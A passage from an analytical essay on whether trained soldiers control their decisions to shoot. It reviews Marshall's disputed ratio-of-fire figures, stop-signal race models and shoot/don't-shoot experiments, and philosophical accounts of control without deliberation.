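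The manuals barely cover willingness to shoot at a person. A soldier can become fast and accurate against plastic figures and still be unable to kill. Another may be willing from her first day in uniform, and may have thought hard about killing and settled the matter before she enlisted. Some writers, such as the former US Army officer Pete Kilner, object on moral grounds to training that leaves soldiers to kill without having done that thinking. Whether training makes soldiers willing to kill is a factual question, and most discussion of it goes back to one set of figures from the Second World War.

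### Marshall's figures

S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became a combat historian for the US Army, wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that on average no more than 15 per cent of the men in an infantry company had fired at the enemy during an engagement. In the most aggressive companies the share reached 20 to 25 per cent. He counted anyone who had used a weapon at all, and he thought most of the others had been in a position to fire.

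Marshall said the figures came from group interviews with about 400 companies in the Pacific and Europe, soon after they had fought. He thought men failed to fire partly because ordinary Americans were brought up to believe that killing was wrong, and could not do it at the decisive moment. After more interviews in Korea in the winter of 1950–51, he reported that over half of the troops there were using their weapons.

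Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who had taught psychology at West Point, made the figures famous again in *On Killing* (1995). He gave firing rates of 15 to 20 per cent for the Second World War, about 55 per cent for Korea and 90 to 95 per cent for Vietnam. He credited the rise mainly to conditioning. The Army had replaced bull's-eyes with man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit, and Grossman thought this had taught soldiers to overcome a deep resistance to killing other people.

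If Grossman is right, training can make soldiers' willingness to shoot automatic, as well as their technique. But his argument depends on a reliable figure for the share of soldiers who fired their weapons in the Second World War, and Marshall's figure is probably unreliable.

Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, looked for the evidence behind Marshall's ratio in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988). Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations. John Westover, who had assisted him in Europe, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. The number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed also changed from one account to another. Even with generous assumptions about the length of each interview, Spiller reckoned that interviewing 400 companies would have taken Marshall until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after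 the war ended. He concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Other historians have added to the doubts. John Whiteclay Chambers interviewed a man who had accompanied Marshall in Korea in 1953 and did not remember him mentioning ratios of fire in private conversation. Robert Engen, a Canadian historian, read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during 1944 and 1945, soon after leading troops in battle. Nothing in the answers suggested mass failure to fire, and some officers complained that their men fired too much.

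Engen's evidence is also limited, because officers may not have noticed who was firing, or may not have wanted to admit that their men were not. The soldiers were Canadian, although it is hard to see why Canadians would have found killing so much easier than Americans did. His questionnaires still make it hard to believe that four out of five infantrymen held their fire without their officers remarking on it, though they do not provide a more reliable firing rate than Marshall's.

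Grossman replied to Engen in the *Canadian Military Journal* in 2009. He accepted that Marshall's methods might fall short of modern standards but thought other evidence supported Marshall's conclusion. In that reply and elsewhere, he has cited the French officer Ardant du Picq, who in the 1860s collected reports of soldiers firing into the air, and historians' estimates that musket-era regiments killed far fewer people than their weapons allowed. He has also cited British trials in which soldiers re-enacted old battles with lasers and scored many more hits than the original troops had. Above all, he pointed out that armies and police forces had adopted the new training and believed it worked.

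Most of this evidence has other explanations. Frightened men in thick smoke shoot badly even if they are trying to kill, while soldiers in a laser trial have no fear of dying. Trainers widely adopted man-shaped targets because they found them convincing or useful. Practice on realistic targets may simply help soldiers find the enemy sooner and hit him more often, which would be reason enough to use them.

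The dates also don't fit Grossman's explanation well. The Army developed Trainfire, its pop-up target programme, in the mid-1950s, after the fighting in Korea had stopped. Trainfire therefore cannot explain a rise in firing rates between 1945 and 1951, which was the larger part of the supposed improvement when measured as a ratio. Korea also differed from the Second World War in its terrain, its weapons and the enemy's habit of attacking in large numbers at close range. Nobody asked comparable soldiers the same question in each war, so the effect of training cannot be isolated.

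Grossman could still be right that some people resist killing and that conditioning weakens that resistance. Many soldiers have described both experiences. But without Marshall's figures, we have no measurement of how common the resistance was, so we can't tell how much training reduced it.

### What remains of claim (C)

Claim (C) depends very little on Marshall's figures. They are about how many men were willing to fire, whereas (C) is about whether some of those who fire deliberate at the time. A man who froze in 1944 might have been agonising over whether to kill or thinking of nothing. If nearly everyone was willing to fire all along, as Engen's evidence suggests, then soldiers had one less obstacle to firing on cue, which makes (C) slightly easier to believe.

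(C) requires the timing of some shots to be automatic. Automatic technique is not enough, because a soldier with perfect technique could still weigh the reasons before using it. The drills, the way soldiers practise them and the short time a close ambush allows all suggest that the timing is sometimes automatic. This evidence is strongest for the first few seconds of an unexpected attack, and much weaker once a team leader has begun to point out targets and order soldiers to start and stop firing. The soldier in the ambush may have fired her first two or three shots before anyone deliberated about these gunmen, but a minute later she is probably shooting at targets her team leader has chosen.

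## Do trained responses leave room for judgement?

The soldier in the ambush may have exercised judgement even if she fired her first shots before she could deliberate. Judgement means telling correctly what a situation requires, and practised recognition sometimes allows a person to do that without weighing reasons. But this takes two abilities. The soldier must be able to withhold a shot that a cue has already prompted, for example when a child steps out in front of the gunmen. She must also have learned to fire in response to the right cues, such as a rifle aimed at her, rather than to any moving figure.

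A soldier can be able to recognise a weapon without being able to stop himself from firing, or the reverse. A soldier who stops easily will still shoot a farmer if he mistakes the farmer's rake for a rifle. One who recognises rifles perfectly may still shoot a man who has just dropped his, because he can't stop in time.

### The race between firing and stopping

Psychologists measure how well people withhold a response with the stop-signal task. A participant at a computer presses a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal (such as a cross in place of the arrow) appears a fraction of a second later, and the participant tries not to press. The computer usually lengthens this delay after each success and shortens it after each failure, so the participant fails about half the time.

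Nobody can time a successful stop directly, because nothing visible happens. Researchers infer the time from a model that treats each trial as a race. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, describe a "go runner" that starts when the arrow appears and a "stop runner" that starts at the stop signal. If the go runner finishes first, the participant presses the key. Stopping therefore fails when:

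response time < signal delay + stopping time

Response time is how long the participant would have taken to respond without a stop signal. Stopping time runs from the stop signal until the participant has cancelled the response, including the time needed to notice the signal. Response times vary from trial to trial, so the failure rate is the share that fall below the sum on the right. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* states the same rule using the cumulative distribution of response times.

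Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier's response times to a target are normally distributed, with an average of 500 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 100 ms. A child steps into her line of fire 200 ms after the target appears, and the soldier needs 220 ms to notice the child and stop. She will fail to stop whenever her response would have taken less than 420 ms. That is 0.8 standard deviations below her average, so she will fail about 21 per cent of the time.

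Suppose practice cuts her average response time to 400 ms and changes nothing else. The limit of 420 ms is then 0.2 standard deviations above her average, so she fails to stop about 58 per cent of the time. The table adds three cases with the same standard deviation.

| Average response | Signal delay | Stopping time | Stopping fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 200 ms | 220 ms | 21% |
| 400 ms | 200 ms | 220 ms | 58% |
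| 400 ms | 200 ms | 170 ms | 38% |
| 400 ms | 200 ms | 120 ms | 21% |
| 400 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 4% |

To fully offset her faster shooting, the soldier would have to cut her stopping time to 120 ms. She probably couldn't, since healthy young adults usually take around 200 ms even when the signal is obvious. Seeing the child sooner would help her much more. If the child is already visible when the target appears, she fails to stop only about 4 per cent of the time, even with her faster response.

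The calculation relies on several assumptions. One is that response times are normally distributed, which is a simplification because real response times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A more important assumption is that the two runners are independent, so that seeing the stop signal does not speed up or slow down a response already under way. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend checking this by comparing response times on failed stops with those on trials without a stop signal. Only fast responses should escape the stop signal, so if responses on failed stops are slower, researchers should not use the model to estimate stopping time. *Inseparability of Go and Stop*, judging by its title, challenges the independence assumption, and *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops versions of the model without it.

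The simple model also assumes that the stop signal always starts the stop runner. But people sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears with the arrow, which gives them plenty of time to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues call these cases trigger failures. A soldier who is staring at muzzle flashes may never register the child, and then it doesn't matter how fast she can stop.

People can also slow down on purpose when they expect to have to stop. Experimenters discourage this because it distorts their estimates, but it could be useful on patrol. If a squad leader warns that there are families in the next street, soldiers may shoot more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

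Training may change stopping time as well as response time. On a range where the right response is always to shoot, a soldier practises only the go runner. If some targets require her to hold fire, she practises the stop runner too, and the rise from 21 to 58 per cent might be much smaller or not happen at all. Under the race model, faster responses can reduce control, but only experiments can measure by how much.

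### Who shoots the wrong person, and when?

People seem to shoot more friends when they are used to shooting. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly fire and the sustained attention to response task*, gave participants guns that emitted infrared light and had research assistants play friends and foes. When most of the people they met were foes, participants fired at foes faster and shot friends more often. Those who were quickest to fire at foes were also more likely to shoot friends by accident. The two experiments had only 7 and 13 participants, but the results fit the worry that soldiers who train on ranges full of targets learn to shoot at any figure.

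*Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar task that 20 male infantry soldiers did on a live-fire range. Silhouettes rose from behind a bank of grass at 25, 50 and 100 metres and stayed up for 600 ms. Each had two white lines. The soldier was to fire one shot if the lines formed a T, and hold his fire if the upright of the T was tilted. He was supposed to shoot at eight in every ten silhouettes.

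Each soldier did the task twice, on different days, once after watching a 49-minute documentary about trains and once after spending 49 minutes pressing a button whenever a digit other than 3 appeared on a screen. After the film, the soldiers fired at 32 per cent of the silhouettes they should have spared, and after the digits they fired at 48 per cent. An instructor who scored only hits and speed would have missed this increase, because the soldiers hit 78 per cent of the targets after the film and 76 per cent after the digits, and their average response time was about 790 ms on both occasions.

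Even the soldiers who had only watched a film made many errors, and slow stopping is unlikely to fully explain this. The tilted line was presumably visible as soon as the silhouette rose, so the signal delay was zero. If individual response times had a standard deviation of 100 ms, as in the invented example, the race model produces 32 per cent errors only if the soldiers took about 750 ms to read the line and stop. A trained soldier can surely stop his finger faster than that. The soldiers may have been slow to read a thin line at up to 100 metres, or some may have started to fire at any silhouette that rose.

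Head and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think repeated firing builds a movement routine that is hard to interrupt, so people often see the sign not to shoot and fire anyway. The soldiers who fired fastest after the digit task did make more of these errors. After the film, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. The digit task also tired the ability that the shooting task required, as Head and colleagues point out, so a long march or dull guard duty might do less harm.

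Fear can have a similar effect. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 police officers films in which a suspect appeared and either drew a gun and fired or surrendered with empty hands. In the frightening version, a cannon shot small plastic bullets at the officers. The officers shot about 12 per cent of the surrendering suspects when the cannon was off and about 18 per cent when it was on. They had served for an average of 15 years, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment in Tactical Science's newsletter.

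Tactical Science reports that officers who mistakenly shot a surrendering suspect fired about 100 ms sooner than officers who correctly shot an armed one, so they were probably not waiting to see a gun. Their eye movements barely changed when the cannon was on. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what they could see. In other words, some of them were responding to the appearance of a suspect instead of a weapon. Stopping faster would have only partly solved that problem.

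Experiments with electric shocks have given less consistent results. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports two experiments in which participants faced an opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. In both, participants shot armed opponents faster and more reliably when threatened with a shock. They also shot more opponents who were holding phones, but only in the larger experiment.

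In *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018) asked 26 male military personnel to tell friends from foes. In the stressful condition, a man received a shock if he shot a friend or failed to shoot a foe. In the other condition, he felt only a vibration. The men shot more friends under stress, even though either mistake brought a shock. But in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) found that the threat of a shock changed how long military personnel took to decide without changing how well they told friend from foe or how ready they were to shoot.

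Gamble and colleagues interpret their participants' behaviour and heart rhythms as signs of ingrained training that works without conscious control and protects against stress. They may be right about the heart rhythms. But protection that comes with killing more friends is only worth having if it prevents enough missed foes, and how many is enough depends on the rules of engagement.

In a 2001 paper in *Military Psychology*, Larsen described a test of 44 Norwegian cadets who had gone almost without sleep on a long combat course. They were ordered to fire at what they expected to be dummies, but the figures were real people. The organisers had secretly made the rifles harmless. The test did not involve split-second targets, but 59 per cent of the cadets still fired.

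Reacting too slowly to a stop signal probably doesn't explain this result. The cadets were ordered to fire and expected dummies, so some may not have realised the targets were people, while others may have had doubts and obeyed anyway. Any who had doubts had time to deliberate, but that didn't stop them from firing. All the cadets were exhausted, so we can't tell from the figure how many would have fired if rested.

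Heller uses several of these experiments to argue that soldiers often decide badly, but error rates in the experiments are a poor guide to error rates in war. Biggs warns in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* that the "fire at this, not at that" form of a shooting task builds in assumptions about the use of force. Head's soldiers had to fire at most of what they saw, whereas a soldier at a village checkpoint should fire at almost nobody. On the other hand, plastic bullets are a mild threat. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, mentions a scenario with an armed attacker in which officers' heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute. Real combat may well produce more mistakes per decision than the laboratory does, but we can't estimate the rate from these experiments.

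### Can people practise holding fire?

People who shoot quickly can also be good at stopping themselves. In *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, Biggs and Pettijohn used several computer tests of self-control and a realistic shooting simulation to see what predicts mistakes. Tactical Science's *Shooting the Wrong Person* reports that, among the 62 active-duty US Navy members who took part, those who were better at stopping shot fewer people they should have spared, even after allowing for marksmanship, while those with faster responses landed more lethal hits on real threats.

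Both effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation improvement in stopping ability went with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in mistaken shots. Still, the result makes the jump from 21 to 58 per cent look less inevitable. If speed and stopping are partly separate abilities, an army might be able to train soldiers in both.

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tried to directly train people's ability to stop a response. They first found that volunteers who were poor at cancelling a response they had already begun shot more simulated civilians. A general tendency to act hastily did not predict these mistakes. Some of the volunteers then practised two tasks that required them to hold back responses, in three one-hour sessions (Association for Psychological Science, *Itchy Trigger Finger?*). The others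 practised searching for objects in pictures.

Volunteers who had practised holding back tended to shoot fewer civilians in a simulation afterwards, while those who had practised searching did not improve, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. This comparison makes it less likely that people improved simply because they had done the simulation before or expected training to help.

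Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of similar training outside a simulator in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* Law enforcement officers took shooting tests before and after the training, using their own service weapons and live ammunition, and their performance improved. Biggs co-authored this study too, so the two results do not come from independent teams.

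A more tightly controlled trial by another team, reported in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* (Harris, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), found no such benefit. The researchers recruited 73 students and published their planned analysis before collecting data. Over 6 to 12 days, half of the students did six sessions in which they searched pictures for a weapon while ignoring a distracting coloured item. The other half did the same search without the distractor. The first group got better at a standard laboratory test of ignoring distractions, but the training made no detectable difference in a test where participants pressed a key if a person on the screen had a gun and did nothing if the person was unarmed.

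The results may differ for two reasons. Only 49 of the 73 students completed the training and the tests afterwards, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. The training was also different, because ignoring a red shape is not much like cancelling a movement one has already begun. If the difference in training explains the results, practice at holding back helps only when it closely resembles the situation where people will need to hold back.

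The 2026 preprint *Cognitive Enhancement of Inhibitory Control* also supports training. After five days, people who had practised withholding responses improved more on a simulated shooting task than people who had practised holding information in memory, and they became more cautious. The simulation used a flat display and measured few aspects of behaviour. A more cautious person can also avoid shooting civilians simply by shooting less, without getting better at telling them apart from legitimate targets.

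The largest improvement followed the training that most resembled a fight. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* describes force-on-force training, in which people face live opponents and use non-lethal ammunition. Before the training, 7 of the 24 participants fired at an unarmed person in a test. Afterwards none did, but all 24 still fired at the aggressor who posed a threat.

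There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time. The reported significance test also looks too favourable. It should depend only on the 7 people whose behaviour changed, but the published value (15.06) is what the formula gives for 17, the number who held fire both times. With 7, the probability of so large a change by chance is still low, but it rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

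Newer studies have made the tests more realistic. *Examining cognition in action* (2025) used laboratory tests of attention to predict performance on combat tasks in augmented reality. In one task, life-size figures appeared for one second each, 25 of them armed and 5 unarmed. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (2026) sends soldiers through a series of rooms and counts how often they fire at an unarmed person. A soldier can make at most four such mistakes per test, so a single one changes the error rate by 25 percentage points. Tests of this kind may therefore be better for comparing groups than for certifying that a particular soldier has good judgement.

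People can probably get better at withholding fire, and practice in realistic encounters is more promising than computer games. But no experiment has measured how many mistaken shots such training prevents in combat, or how quickly the benefit fades.

### Recognising what a situation calls for

A soldier who could stop instantly would still need to know when to stop. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about real fires to find out how people make good decisions in seconds. They said they usually knew what to do as soon as they saw what kind of fire it was, and rarely compared options, though he had expected them to compare at least two.

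Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It works in roughly these steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type from a few cues, such as the colour of the smoke.
2. Recognising the type tells him what to expect next, what he can hope to achieve and which action usually works.
3. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that action. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the action or moves on to the next one that comes to mind.
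4. If events do not match his expectations, he reconsiders what type of situation he is in.

In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The fire did not respond to water as it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant did not know at the time why he gave the order, but he was responding to cues that were good reasons to leave.

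*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research on how people decide outside the laboratory. In one chapter, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory, under which people should weigh up options systematically, is the wrong standard for most human decisions.

Police decisions to shoot seem to fit Klein's account in part. *Norwegian Police Use of Firearms* draws on interviews with officers who had used their guns on duty. The officers relied on recognition from earlier experience and responded to cues, often at short range and under stress, but they combined intuition with analysis. These interviews have the same weakness as Klein's, because people who describe a decision afterwards may report reasons they worked out later or leave out brief deliberation they have forgotten.

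In the ambush, the soldier has time only for the first two steps. She recognises muzzle flashes at close range as a near ambush, and the drill supplies the action. The later steps would let her adapt if the situation turned out to be different. If she expects gunmen and a child appears, the mismatch could prompt her to hold her fire, provided she notices it before she shoots.

### When practised intuition deserves trust

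Klein collected examples of experts whose intuition was right. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In 2009 they published a joint paper, subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*, on when to trust it. They settled on two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that cues available to the person really do predict what will happen or what will work.
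- The person has had long practice in that environment, with feedback that is quick and clear enough for them to learn what the cues mean.

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick individual shares or predict distant political events generally meet neither, however experienced they are. An environment can be regular and still uncertain. Kahneman and Klein gave the examples of poker and war, where good moves reliably improve the odds but can still fail.

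They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel sure when the story in their heads is coherent, which can happen with very little evidence. A soldier's feeling that a man is hostile should therefore be trusted only if her training and experience have made such feelings accurate.

Perrin and colleagues (1993) found that experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. A bias here is a systematic error, such as giving the latest report on an aircraft more weight than it deserves. If years of service do not remove such errors, rank and experience are poor evidence of good intuition.

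The finding is still compatible with the two conditions, and may even illustrate them. An air-defence officer tracks many aircraft, nearly all of them harmless. He seldom learns whether a pilot who worried him had hostile intentions, so he has had plenty of experience but little useful feedback. But some biases may survive even excellent feedback. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare officers who had practised on many simulated attacks and been corrected promptly with officers who had only served longer.

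Some police training has tried to teach people which cues to use. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2022) compared traditional firearms training for police cadets with training on where to look and what to attend to. The traditional group got better at hitting a geometric shape quickly, while the cadets who had learned where to look made better decisions in filmed scenarios with live ammunition. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024) tested similar training in a separate experiment. Both groups came close to a perfect score, so the test could show little improvement in decisions, but the cadets with the newer training did improve in how they carried out their responses.

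Feedback may work quickly when the cue is simple. According to the 2026 police review, 20 minutes of practice at recognising weapons, with feedback, reduced officers' mistakes. Unlike hostile intent, a gun has a shape that people can learn, and a trainer can tell the officer at once whether an object was a gun or a phone.

### Combat tasks that meet the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein noted that a professional can have real expertise in some parts of a job and none in others. A soldier's intuition may likewise be excellent at one task and worthless at another she does the same day. The table applies their two conditions to some common combat tasks. The verdicts are estimates, since nobody has measured most of these tasks directly.

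| Task | Do the cues predict the right response? | Do soldiers get practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a rifle aimed at them at close range | Usually | Yes, if exercises include unarmed people and people on their own side |
| Recognising enemy soldiers in uniform | Usually, in good light | Yes |
| Sorting people on entering a room | Partly, since hands and weapons help but an armed person may be a friend | Yes, in force-on-force exercises |
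| Deciding whether an approaching car carries a bomb | Weakly | Rarely |
| Telling fighters from armed civilians by how they behave | Weakly, and it varies from place to place | Rarely |
| Identifying a hostile aircraft | Partly | Mostly in simulators, because attacks are rare |
| Judging how much harm to civilians would be excessive | No simple cue | Little, and often late |

Fast trained responses are easiest to defend for the first three tasks, where the cues are visible and an instructor can say straight away whether the soldier got it right. Even so, a soldier needs the right exercises to learn the cues. On a range where every figure is hostile, she gets instant feedback about her aim but none about whether she should have fired.

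The approaching car is a much harder case. Suppose one car in ten thousand carries a bomb, and any driver who fails to slow down alarms the guards. Most of those drivers will be distracted, frightened or unable to read the sign. A guard who lets them through learns that they were harmless, but she may serve for a year without meeting a bomber, so she never learns how to recognize one. Worse, if she shoots a driver and nobody investigates, she may go on believing she was right.

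Simulators can supply the rare cases, which makes them especially useful in training for checkpoints and air defence. But their designers choose the cues. If the hostile drivers in an exercise always accelerate and the innocent ones always brake, soldiers will quickly and accurately learn a rule that may not hold on a real road. Soldiers can learn to respond to a computer's recommendation in the same way. This is one way they can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

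An enemy can also make reliable cues unreliable. Fighters who know that soldiers look for uniforms may stop wearing them and may hide their rifles until the last moment. Fire commanders do not have this problem, because fires do not change their behaviour to deceive them. A soldier's practised intuition can therefore become dangerous without feeling any different to her, so she needs new training as the enemy's methods change.

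The last task in the table differs from the others because a soldier has to weigh lives against military advantage, for example when gunmen in a crowded school are killing her comrades. No instructor can show her a correct answer within seconds. Practised recognition can help her see that the case is hard, but it is much less likely to help her decide what to do.

In the ambush, the muzzle flashes are a good cue because they come from people shooting at the patrol from close range, and soldiers can practise responding to them hundreds of times. Standard ambush drills may never include a child. A soldier who has practised only against gunmen may be fast, accurate and right to fire, yet poorly prepared to stop when she sees the child.

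## Can a person control an act without deliberating about it?

Suppose the soldier in the ambush had practised stopping as well as shooting, so that she would have held her fire for the child. She still fired before she could weigh any reasons. Claim (A), that control requires deliberation at the time, implies that she did not control her shot, even though she would have stopped for the child. Many philosophers would disagree, and some have developed an account of control that distinguishes her from a soldier who could not have stopped.

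### The regress argument

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that people must be able to act for reasons without deliberating, because deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. A woman with a job offer decides to think it over, considers the salary before the commute, and then decides she has thought enough. If she had to deliberate before each of these steps, she could never begin.

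The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose that people control an act only if they first deliberate about it, and that they must also control the deliberation. The second assumption is reasonable, since a panicky thought that ran through the soldier's head against her will would not give her control of her rifle. The two assumptions lead to a regress:

1. The soldier controls her shot only if she first deliberates about whether to shoot.
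2. Deliberating is also an act, so she controls it only if she first deliberates about whether and how to do it.
3. That earlier deliberation needs a still earlier one, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so nobody controls anything.

People obviously control some of what they do, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Arpaly and Schroeder think it doesn't help to require only that a person be capable of deliberating, because the deliberation she might have done would raise the same problem. They conclude that people can respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and do so all the time, even while deliberating. On their view, deliberation is a valuable tool for difficult situations that people need only now and then.

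The argument also appears in Arpaly and Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire*, and a reviewer of the book called the argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have several defences. They could, for example, stop the regress by saying that deliberation is an exception, which a person controls directly without having to think about it first. But they would then have to explain why people can directly control their thinking and not, say, the return of a tennis serve.

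Even if the regress argument succeeds, it refutes only the claim that every controlled act requires deliberation, and (A) is a narrower claim about force. A court can require jurors to deliberate before they convict without requiring them to deliberate before they sit down. Campaigners could likewise demand deliberation before killing, as a safeguard or a mark of respect. But they could no longer defend that demand by saying that people cannot control an act without deliberating about it.

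### Do skilled people act for reasons?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubted that skilled people respond to reasons at all while absorbed in what they are doing. He argued this in a 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, criticizing John McDowell of the University of Pittsburgh. The two debated the question for years.

Dreyfus called this kind of activity "absorbed coping" and thought it involved neither concepts nor thoughts. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, reports that Dreyfus likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers, and a skilled person to a pilot following a radio beacon that gives a warning only if the plane strays off course. Dreyfus wrote that "when the pilot is on the beam there is no experience at all". In his view, if the brain detects that something is wrong, an alarm interrupts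 the activity and the person starts to pay attention. He accepted that people can step back and reflect, but thought that doing so disrupts their performance.

McDowell replied that an adult's mind can be involved in an action without her stepping back to reflect on it, because her concepts still shape what she notices and does. Dreyfus (2013) quotes McDowell's complaint that a detached mind "is just what I mean to oppose", but objects that a capacity cannot pervade someone's actions while she is not exercising it.

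One of their examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base once he began thinking about them. In *Mind, Reason and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the dispute, McDowell says that even when Knoblauch was playing well and not thinking about his throws, he knew what he was doing and why. He was trying to get a runner out. McDowell also thinks an absorbed chess master can explain why he made a particular move. A reviewer of the collection objects that such explanations may be banal and may leave out why the player did that particular thing at that moment.

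The objection matters for the ambush. The soldier can truthfully say she fired because people were shooting at her patrol, but so could a soldier who would also have shot the child. Being able to give a reason afterwards is therefore weak evidence of control. Knowing what the soldier would have done if the scene had been different would be better evidence.

Dreyfus and McDowell largely agree about that sort of sensitivity. According to *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010), both stress bodily skill, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, and responsiveness to the opportunities for action it offers. Neither thinks that skilled people have to deliberate before acting, so neither supports (A).

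Dreyfus did make one claim that would count against (B), the view that a well-trained soldier controls her lawful shot. Zahavi reports that, for Dreyfus, a person who is totally absorbed ceases to be a subject. If there was no subject when the rifle fired, it is hard to see who controlled it. Zahavi rejects Dreyfus's claim and thinks that absorbed people still experience their actions from a first-person point of view, even without concepts. Soldiers' accounts of firefights seem to fit Zahavi's description better, since many soldiers vividly remember firing.

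### Quick thinking and attention

Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, disagrees with both philosophers' assumption that skilled people do not deliberate when they act quickly. She argues that people consciously deliberate even in lightning chess, which gives each player one minute for the whole game. *How Fast Can You Think?* describes an experiment in which four accomplished players said aloud whatever came to mind during such games. Beforehand, they doubted they could do this without slowing down too much.

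If chess players can deliberate that fast, perhaps soldiers can too. But in a 40-move game, one minute allows an average of 1.5 seconds per move, about twice as long as the soldiers tested by Head and colleagues took to shoot. A player can also think during her opponent's turn, and when she talks about the position, she may be commenting on a move she has already chosen. Montero's argument is a good reason not to assume that every fast shot is thoughtless, but (C) is only the claim that some soldiers fire without deliberating.

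Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, think nearly all skilled action combines automatic processes with attentive control, which they call "meshed control". The attentive part deals mainly with strategy, and it does more as the task gets harder. An experienced driver, for instance, hardly notices her feet on the pedals but watches a lorry drifting out of its lane. All three had already challenged Dreyfus in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011), which opens with his statement that fully absorbed coping has no place for "mindfulness".

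Experiments have found that experts can often do a second task without performing worse at the first, and that they remember little about their own movements. These findings could mean that skill is automatic, but they could also mean that experts attend to strategy rather than to movements they have practiced, as Christensen and colleagues suggest.

For a soldier, strategy would mostly mean attending to the people in front of her, which does not require deliberation. She can watch a man's hands, and hold her fire when they come up empty, without weighing any reasons. But the middle view implies that she needs some attention to spare. If exhaustion or fear uses it up, only the automatic part of her control may remain, and with that alone she may not be able to tell an empty hand from one holding a weapon.

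### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of control that does not depend on how an action feels or how long it takes. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they asked what sort of control people need if they are to be morally responsible for what they do. They are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their acts even if every act has causes that go back to before they were born. The control they had in mind, "guidance control", has two conditions:

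- The process that leads to the act is moderately responsive to reasons.
- The process is the person's own.

To apply the first condition, we imagine the same process operating in circumstances that give the person a strong reason to act differently, and ask what would happen. Fischer and Ravizza use it to explain why some people are not responsible for what they do. For example, a person with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to. Her fear would keep her indoors even if she had an excellent reason to leave.

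A process is moderately responsive to reasons if it recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern and would produce a different act in at least one possible situation where there is a sufficient reason for one. Fischer and Ravizza thought one such situation was enough because a process that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This standard seems too weak for killing, since a soldier who would hold his fire only if his own mother stepped out in front of him might meet it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets a stricter condition, requiring the person to respond to strong reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.

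The condition applies to the process that actually produced the act. A soldier's perfect classroom answers about when she would hold her fire are therefore irrelevant if a different process takes over in an ambush. But there is no obvious rule for deciding where one process ends and another begins. If the process in the ambush is only "fire when you see a muzzle flash", it responds to nothing but the flash, whereas it may respond to a great deal if it also includes her eyesight, her attention and everything she practised. The wider description seems fairer as long as those abilities were working when she fired.

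Fischer and Ravizza's second condition is that a person must own the process that produces her behaviour. This excludes people whose behaviour responds to reasons only because someone has manipulated them, for example by brainwashing. To own a process, a person has to "take responsibility" for it. She must see that her actions affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base both beliefs on her evidence. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because he knew what he was relying on.

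### Tracking and tracing

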